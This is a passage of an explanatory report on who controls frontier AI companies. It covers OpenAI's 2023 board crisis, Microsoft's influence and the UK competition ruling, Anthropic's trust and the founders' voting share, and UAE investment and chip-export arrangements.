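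The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, but not a full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had moved too fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

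Both accounts agree that the directors no longer trusted Altman, but they conflict over safety. According to the summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as a safety concern, because a director who thinks she is being misled about safety checks can worry about safety without having a particular dangerous product in mind.

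Sworn testimony has since given the former directors some support. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, and Murati said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Parameter, a minor news site, reports that Sutskever also said he had told the board in 2023 that Altman's conduct was "not conducive" to developing safe AI. If so, safety played some part in at least one of the four votes, which is hard to reconcile with the published summary. The review's independence was also limited, because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had both joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back.

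### A check on the board, or power without one?

The staff had a reasonable complaint. The directors, whom nobody could vote out, had upended a company on which hundreds of livelihoods depended and given only one vague sentence of explanation. In Bovens's terms, the directors had not explained themselves to any forum, and the revolt was the only sanction they were likely to face.

But the staff and Microsoft answered to nobody for how they used this power. Employees owed no duty to the nonprofit's public beneficiaries, and many had shares to sell. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake. Together they forced out directors whose job was to question the chief executive, before anyone outside the board had heard its evidence.

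The case for calling this a check is weaker because the outcome did not depend on whether the charge against Altman was true. The same letter and job offers would have protected a chief executive who had badly misled his board, as long as his staff liked him and an investor wanted to employ them. The episode punished a board that had explained too little, but it also left Altman much harder to dismiss than OpenAI's charter suggested.

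The Brookings commentary is more hopeful about staff power, arguing that AI researchers often care more about risks than their bosses do and calling them society's "first line of defense and its last". OpenAI's employees have pushed for safety at other times, but in 2023 they used their greatest show of strength to restore their boss. The commentary's suggestion that staff elect a board member looks more useful. Such a director could have warned the others how the company would react and explained the board's reasons to the staff.

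### Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors

On 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible directors in a text thread with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. GeekWire reported that the trial revealed most of the names. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

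Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith called Summers "so mercurial" and too risky, but Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the deal, and asked whether the Microsoft executives could "live with it". Nadella asked to phone Summers that night, and Summers got the seat.

Nadella had no legal power to veto board candidates, although California Insider describes him as having vetoed some. He testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his views, and Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors had formally appointed the new ones. Nadella also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to People Matters. The thread does not prove that Greene or Gordon would otherwise have been appointed. But while Altman was trying to get his job back, he asked Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier, who should supervise him, and Microsoft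 ruled people out for its own commercial reasons. This is good evidence of influence because it comes from messages sent at the time, and the senders confirmed it under oath.

None of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety. He said he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough "maturity" to ensure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

In December 2023 Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the nonprofit's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while the UK's Competition and Markets Authority was investigating the partnership. The loss probably mattered little, since Microsoft's leverage came from its computers and contracts, and its executives were in regular contact with OpenAI's.

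### The UK decision on influence and control

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023 because of Microsoft's possible role in Altman's return. UK merger law recognises three levels of control, from lowest to highest: material influence, de facto control (the ability to determine a company's policy) and outright legal control. The CMA can review a deal that moves a buyer from one level to the next.

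Microsoft admitted that it had had material influence since 2019, but too much time had passed for the CMA to review how it gained that influence. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. On 5 March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not, and that the CMA therefore had no jurisdiction over the partnership.

Although the result favoured Microsoft, the CMA found that the company had a "high level" of material influence over OpenAI and used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. Computing power was an important source of pressure. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software developer whose product competed with one of Microsoft's, and the collaboration never happened. Many details are redacted from the published text, so outsiders can't judge how directly Microsoft caused this.

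OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither level of control. By September 2024, it was describing ways Microsoft could influence five critical inputs. The two companies were renegotiating their computing deal around then, which gave OpenAI a motive to stress its dependence on Microsoft. It may have had a motive to play down that dependence earlier.

The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. The board had dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft, and OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the letter. The CMA also thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Both findings can be true, since the staff needed another employer to go to and Microsoft could hire only those willing to move.

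OpenAI had meanwhile become less dependent on Microsoft. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive, SoftBank and Nvidia. In January 2025, six weeks before the CMA's decision, Microsoft loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. The law firm Macfarlanes noted that important parts of the partnership had changed during the 15-month inquiry. The CMA ruled on the partnership as it then stood, so its decision does not show that Microsoft lacked de facto control under the 2023 terms. The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* reports that the campaign group Foxglove called the authority "defanged" and pointed to government pressure on regulators to support growth. Still, there is fairly good evidence that OpenAI acted against Microsoft's interests, which would have made a finding of de facto control hard to defend.

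Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" because it could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and its own researchers. A supplier in that position can press its customer hard, but it would damage itself by cutting the customer off.

### Shivon Zilis and the Musk trial

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years, and left in February 2018. He stayed connected to the organisation through Shivon Zilis, an executive at his companies who sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023. She had twins with Musk in 2021, but this became public only in 2022 (Fortune, 2026).

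Evidence at the trial showed that Zilis in effect passed information between Musk and the people running OpenAI, and that she did so until he founded xAI in 2023, according to Hadas Gold in *How a mother of Elon Musk’s children became a key witness*. OpenAI's lawyers said she had continued to serve Musk from inside the organisation after relations soured and had helped with his plans to recruit its staff, California Insider reported. Asked whether passing information to Musk had been part of her job on the board, Zilis answered, "Certainly not."

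The testimony establishes access and perhaps help with recruitment, but it is weak evidence that Musk could steer OpenAI. While Zilis was a director, OpenAI took two more large investments from Microsoft, whose partnership with OpenAI Musk publicly criticised. OpenAI also had a legal reason to stress how well informed Musk was, because the more he had known early on, the harder it was for him to justify waiting until 2024 to sue.

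In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission and Microsoft of helping them, and he asked the court to remove Altman from the board. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found, after deliberating for about two hours, that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had too much say over the board.

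Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Appeals courts are reluctant to reopen questions of fact.

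### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI had wanted to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, can act for the public when a charity's assets are at stake. They had leverage because about half of a planned $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the restructuring. OpenAI changed its plan so that the nonprofit kept control, and the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose alongside profit.

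Microsoft received 27% of the new company (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025), and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%. Later share issues have reduced each stake to around 23%. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's services, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing (Fortune, 2025).

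The Foundation holds a special class of shares with the sole right to appoint the company's directors, so the size of a shareholder's stake does not decide who sits on the board. The table draws on the terms the two states published in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

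| Who | Main powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation board | Appoints and removes the company's directors. Must approve a sale of the company or a change to its mission | Shares nearly all its members with the company's board, and may choose to give up its special shares |
| Foundation's safety committee | Can halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | Answers to the Foundation board |
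| Company board | Oversees management. Must consider only the mission on safety and security questions | The Foundation can replace its members |
| Microsoft | Large shareholding and commercial contracts | Has no right to appoint directors |
| Attorneys general | Receive advance notice of major changes, 21 days in California's case, and California can hold regular meetings with OpenAI | Notice is not a veto, so they might have to go to court |

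Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, and its failure supports Weissman's argument.

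The overlap between the boards is the weakest part of the design. In May 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. California's terms required a second Foundation-only director by late October 2026. Two such directors could raise concerns, but the others could still outvote them.

### Who can remove the chief executive today

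The company's board can dismiss Altman. The states' conditions do not mention the chief executive, but under ordinary Delaware corporate practice a board appoints and removes the company's officers. If the board refused to dismiss him, the Foundation could replace its members with people who would. Microsoft can neither dismiss Altman nor replace board members, and the attorneys general could at most ask a court to intervene.

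Altman sits on both boards. The company's board had seven members in May 2026, including him, and four votes would normally be enough to remove him, the same number as in 2023. The other six all joined or kept their seats in or after the settlement that restored him.

Staff could still threaten to leave, though one rival would find it harder to absorb a company of about 4,500 employees quickly. The threat would lose much of its force if AI systems could do the researchers' work. A stock market listing would add pressure from shareholders. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential papers for a possible share offering, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Under the present terms, new shareholders could not vote on directors, but they could sell their shares within minutes of hearing that the board had dismissed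 Altman.

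## Anthropic's trustees and founders

A small group of outside trustees who own no shares in Anthropic can choose and dismiss most of its board. Seven of its founders control almost all other shareholder votes. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but the people who bought them can't outvote either group.

### What the trust can do

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, with outsiders as its trustees. It is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so it serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees must use their powers to make the company balance its shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. They hold Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors.

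The original plan, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it, gave the trust one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four. A pseudonymous analyst, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had elected whom by early October 2026:

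- The trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.
- Holders of common stock elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president.
- Investors from earlier funding rounds elected Yasmin Razavi.

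With one seat empty, the trust had chosen three of the six directors. Under the charter in force at the time, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He and the two other directors the trust had not chosen could therefore prevail on most questions, even if all three of the trust's choices opposed them. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, which they had left open for more than four months.

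Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important decisions. Anthropic's own account mentions only a right to notice, so any blocking would probably have to be done by the directors the trust elects.

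This matters most for model releases. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who co-wrote *AI Governance by Phone Call*, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releases. If the chief executive wanted to release a dangerous model, the trustees could warn him, press their directors to intervene, or replace directors who refused, but replacing them could easily take longer than releasing the model. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has an explicit right to halt a release.

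### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic has since said they do so "in consultation with" the company.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month. One seat was empty.

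The first trustees included two people with a background in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre on AI alignment, left for the US government's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of today's testing centre. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, left because of a potential conflict of interest. None of the current trustees has made a career in AI safety, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such a body may be equipped to hire and fire directors, but less equipped to judge whether managers have understated a model's risks.

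*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he went easy on the company as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to please its managers, and a ban on owning shares doesn't remove that reason.

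### One share with 50.1% of the votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes a single share of Class F stock that Anthropic issues to a company owned by seven co-founders. The share pays nothing, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

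The members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic told Dina that it was still fair to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. If A is the number of Class A votes, the number of votes F on the founders' single share is

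F = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004A

Suppose the founders personally own 1 billion of 10 billion Class A shares (both figures are invented). They propose a merger, and every outside shareholder votes against it.

| | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' Class F share | 10.04 billion | 0 |
| Founders' own Class A shares | 1 billion | 0 |
| All other Class A shares | 0 | 9 billion |
| Total | 11.04 billion (55.1%) | 9 billion (44.9%) |

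The merger goes through. Selling another 10 billion shares to outsiders would not help them, because the Class F share's votes would also double. The filing warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the share, so four of them can settle a shareholder vote on their own. If there is no majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), and the merger in the example would fail.

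The founders' control ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. If the rule counts only the remaining founders, two people could control the share once the group shrinks to three. Once their control lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Public shareholders could then vote on only some of the directors each year, and the trust would still elect the majority.

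The founders keep this power even if they give away almost all of their shares. Each of the seven owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, so the founders together owned about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

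Anthropic justifies the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They know the technology well, and in theory holding a majority of the votes protects them from investors who want faster releases. But the founders also have a financial interest. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, and the fifth that each plans to keep was worth about $4 billion. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the change.

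Investors often accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class have also outperformed comparable stocks in their first three years. But high returns are not evidence that founders will handle dangerous models well, because much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people who own no shares.

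### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

At two rival developers, one person has more voting power than Anthropic's seven founders combined. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025, despite owning roughly 13% of the company, because his special shares carry ten votes each. Elon Musk had about 79% of the votes at SpaceX before it took over his AI company, xAI, though the takeover and later share issues may have changed that figure. Each could elect a whole board alone, whereas Anthropic's founders elect three of seven directors. Unlike Anthropic's founders, though, Zuckerberg loses votes if he gives enough of his shares away.

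### Who could remove whom

The trust and the founders each control part of the route to removing Anthropic's leaders.

| Position | Who can remove the holder | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One of the trust's four directors | The trustees | Founders and outside shareholders have no ordinary vote on these seats |
| One of the other three directors | Shareholders, which in practice means at least four founders | Outsiders hold at most 49.9% of the votes |
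| A trustee | The other trustees, by electing someone else when the one-year term ends | Nobody outside the trust has a vote |
| The chief executive | The board, by majority vote | Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the seven seats |

The directors appointed by the trust could dismiss Amodei if all four of their seats were full and all four agreed. With one seat empty, they would need one of the other three directors to vote with them, or Amodei to stay out of the decision. Even if they dismissed him, the founders could keep him on the board.

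Amodei might also be able to resist the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule it if Anthropic's employees join them. Under the filing, employees other than the founders receive a separate class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on certain matters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that employees lose this stock if they go to work for a rival.

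OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023 in support of their dismissed chief executive, whereas Anthropic's staff could support theirs without making that threat. This process is more orderly, and it gives a formal role to the people who know the most about the models. But most employees own shares or hope to, and they may be loyal to the founders who hired them. Before dismissing Amodei, the trustees would have to consider whether the staff would take his side.

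Outside shareholders have little recourse beyond selling their shares. Delaware law lets them sue controlling shareholders who enrich themselves at the company's expense, but winning a suit would not by itself put new people on the board.

### The case for trustees without shares

Anthropic's argument for the trust begins with externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people outside it. A customer can bargain with Anthropic over the price of Claude, but a person harmed by someone else's use of Claude cannot. The company thinks that AI could create externalities on an unprecedented scale, including national security risks and threats to humanity, and that the law has not caught up.

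Ordinary corporate governance does little for the public. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but the public couldn't hold to account a director who always chose profit. The trust is meant to put pressure on directors by creating what Anthropic calls "a different kind of stockholder", one with power over directors and no money at stake.

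Anthropic expects the trustees to intervene in rare, extreme decisions rather than in everyday business, where it thinks safety and commercial success usually go together. For example, the trustees could make sure that managers have reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models against theft by foreign states, even if a rival might reach the market first.

This is a plausible account of how a trustee could resist shareholders. The trust's design deals only with that source of pressure, though, and other sources mattered more at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's independent directors had no shares either, and they still gave way to the staff. Trustees who ignore the share price still need a functioning company if they want to influence what it builds.

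### Doubts about independence and power

Nobody outside Anthropic and the trust chooses the trustees. Frazier called this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in selecting the initial trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

By Bovens's test, the trustees hold Anthropic's directors to account, but no comparable forum holds the trustees to account. The public cannot question them or vote them out. The trustees' closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is useful, but it does not require anyone to judge their performance. Their one-year terms provide some discipline, but only their fellow trustees can enforce it.

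Giving outsiders a say in appointing trustees would be complicated. If shareholders elected the trustees, the trust would lose its purpose, and government appointments would give officials influence over a company they also regulate. As a compromise, several independent bodies, such as universities or scientific academies, could each nominate one trustee, so that Anthropic could no longer influence every appointment.

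An older criticism was that the trust might have no usable power. In 2024 the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Most changes to the trust need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other shareholders, but under a "failsafe" that Anthropic had itself disclosed, large enough supermajorities of shareholders can act without the trustees. Anthropic had not published the thresholds, so outsiders could not tell whether abolishing the trust would be nearly impossible or fairly easy.

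Anthropic replied that it had always called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes in an untested design. It said the required supermajorities would rise as the trust gained power. It also said that Amazon and Google, the investors critics worried about most, held no voting shares and so would not be part of a supermajority.

Part of the criticism is now out of date. In early October 2026, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, and later that month the Wall Street Journal article criticized the rules as undisclosed. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus on 26 October.

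The new voting structure also changes who threatens the trust. Outside investors hold at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they could not reach a supermajority of all votes without the founders. The founders apparently can overrule the trustees with employees' support. The trust is therefore well protected against investors but much less so against the people who run the company, whose decisions the trust's directors are supposed to check.

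### What the trust has done so far

The trust has used its power to appoint directors. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority. That majority lasted only until Kreps resigned. The trustees have also appointed new trustees, including Bernanke and Stubbs.

Nobody has reported the trust removing a director, rejecting a candidate Anthropic wanted, or opposing the company over a model. This may mean that the two have agreed, the trustees settle disagreements in private, or they avoid conflict. Outsiders cannot tell whether the threat of removal is effective until the trust and the company visibly disagree. There is now strong evidence that the trust has formal authority, but almost none that it has authority in practice over anything except appointments.

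Two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. But because the trust alone elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, so an arrangement intended to strengthen outside oversight gave a founder a role in nominating directors.

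### What Amazon, Google and Broadcom can do

Anthropic's largest corporate investors have few formal rights. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them. It converts to voting Class A stock only if they sell it to someone unconnected with them. Amazon has also agreed to limit its stake to 12%. Before the listing, investors from earlier funding rounds had a reserved board seat, but the founders' share now controls the vote on all three seats the trust does not fill.

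Money and computing power give these companies more leverage than their shares do. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand before it went public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the offering and a private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion more after costs. Some of that came from suppliers, including Google, which bought about $10 billion of shares. That purchase halved the $20 billion in further financing that Anthropic could request from Google.

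Google can make its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo, but Anthropic redacted the targets in the published contract. Outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to missing one, or how much pressure Google could apply if it did. A developer that needs to reach a revenue target to pay for computers has a reason to release a model early, regardless of who elects its directors.

Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to take up to $42 billion of the rent as debt instead of cash, at 9% interest, or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. It also bought about $1 billion of shares at the listing. Broadcom is therefore a supplier, lender and shareholder, but it doesn't have enough votes to choose a director.

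Anthropic is less dependent on any one supplier of computing power than OpenAI was in 2023, when Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, under contracts worth $269 billion, so none of them could shut Anthropic down as easily as Microsoft could have shut down OpenAI. There is no public evidence that any of them has used a contract to change one of Anthropic's decisions about AI models. However, Amazon took its safety concerns to Bessent at the Treasury without using a contract or a vote.

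## Sheikh Tahnoon: a national security adviser who invests in AI

Anthropic's investors include MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He also chairs G42, the country's main AI company, which builds and runs data centres. He is a brother of the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s crypto venture, WSJ says* reports that in 2023 he took charge of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state fund worth about $1 trillion.

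### Whom he answers to

Tahnoon answers to his brother, who can dismiss him. The UAE has no political parties. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half the members of its national assembly, which can only advise. In Bovens's terms, the forum with the power to punish Tahnoon consists of his brother alone, who need not listen to anyone else's complaints.

A US official with Tahnoon's business interests would normally have to sell them or get a waiver, as Sacks did. In Abu Dhabi, combining public office with investing is government policy, and his power comes from his offices. He holds no office in the United States, so any influence he has over American AI is informal. Nobody there can dismiss him, but US officials can deny him chips and American companies can turn down his money.

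### What MGX owns

G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, launched MGX in 2024. By June 2026, MGX held stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The table adds details from The National (2026), Aletihad (2026) and Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026).

| Company | Funding round | Size or valuation | MGX's own contribution |
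|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | Valued at $300 billion | "Major", but no public figure |
| xAI | Series E, January 2026 | Raised $20 billion | No public figure |
| Anthropic | Series G, February 2026 | Valued at $380 billion | "Hundreds of millions" under discussion just before the deal |
| Anthropic | Series H, May 2026 | Raised $65 billion, valued at $965 billion | No public figure |

Nobody has reported that MGX received a board seat or special voting rights at any of the three companies. It could do little with ordinary votes, because Anthropic's founders and trustees, the OpenAI Foundation and Musk choose the boards.

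MGX co-led Anthropic's February round, but that was less significant than it sounds. If it invested $500 million, it bought about 0.13% of the company. Even $5 billion in the May round would have bought only about 0.5%.

### Why the companies took the money

Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, then changed its mind. In a July 2025 message to staff that Wired published, Amodei argued that it would be hard to stay at the frontier without Gulf money. He wanted investors with a purely financial stake, but conceded that the prospect of further investment could give them some soft power. By June 2026 Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing. One investor told Semafor that the company was in "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. xAI also raised its money largely to pay for computing.

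An investor without votes could still have influence in the way Amodei conceded, because a company that expects to ask for more money next year has a reason not to offend the people who have it. MGX had raised $49 billion for an AI fund by July 2026, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. But Anthropic raised more than that in May alone, and its November listing brought in more still. MGX's leverage over Anthropic was probably greatest before the listing. OpenAI, which is still private, may have more reason to keep MGX happy. There is no public evidence that MGX has asked any of the three to change a model, a release date or a policy.

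### Data-centre sites and electricity

A large site with enough electricity is harder to replace than MGX's money, which another investor can provide. G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that covers about 26 square kilometres and is meant to reach 5 gigawatts. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a joint project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*.

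Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), an entry in the research group's data-centre directory, estimates that the first gigawatt will cost about $38 billion and be running by early 2028. That gigawatt would provide the computing power of about 2 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

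That would make G42 something like OpenAI's landlord. G42 could delay an expansion, or favour another customer if electricity ran short. OpenAI could not move quickly, because each pair of buildings takes about 18 months to build. To run its models there, OpenAI would also have to keep copies of the model weights on the site, so the security of the weights would depend partly on G42's staff. Iran has also threatened the site. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said the UAE's help against Iran did not prove that it could keep a data centre secure.

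OpenAI has other data centres, though, and G42's buildings are of little use without American chips. Tahnoon's bargaining power over OpenAI therefore depends on decisions in Washington, where he has lobbied for years.

### The chip agreement of May 2025

Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and attended the unveiling of the campus with the UAE's president. The two governments announced a technology partnership, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get 20% of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. The UAE promised to match its own data-centre investment with investment in the United States, and to keep the chips from being diverted or misused.

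Tahnoon had sought advanced chips from the Biden administration, whose officials worried that China might gain access to Emirati data centres. Sacks, working under his ethics waiver, reportedly played a leading part in the deal on the American side. Lutnick's Commerce Department was responsible for the licences.

Sacks argued publicly that refusing chips to the Gulf would push it towards Chinese suppliers. He also thought smuggling would be easy to detect, because an inspector could visit a data centre and count the racks. Counting would reveal whether hardware had been removed, but a Chinese company could still rent the chips over the internet. To detect that, inspectors would need to know who the customers were and what they were running.

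Deliveries were slower than the headline figure suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about a third of its planned allocation for one year. Using an industry estimate that a rack of 72 such chips draws 140 kilowatts, 35,000 chips would need

(35,000 ÷ 72) × 140 kW ≈ 68 megawatts

so they would fill about a third of the campus's first 200-megawatt phase. Around May 2026 the UAE's embassy announced that the first batch had arrived, but Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* noted that it gave few details about the chips. On 18 November 2026 Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with no computing power in use, and projected that the first 200 megawatts would start in December. Its latest detailed satellite image was a year old, however. No public source gives the number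 of chips delivered by late 2026.

### From licences to a list of approved buyers

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for many of these exports. The text, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), treats Tahnoon's various roles differently:

- UAE government agencies can import advanced chips without a licence, and their approval has no expiry date.
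- G42 and a related company, Core42, can do the same until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep the privilege.
- MGX still needs licences, but the department intends to review applications involving it "favorably".
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries also need no licence. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft are on the list, but Anthropic is not.

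The approval covers government agencies but not state-owned companies or contractors. That limit could be hard to enforce because Sheikh Tahnoon both advises the government on security and chairs a company the approval does not cover.

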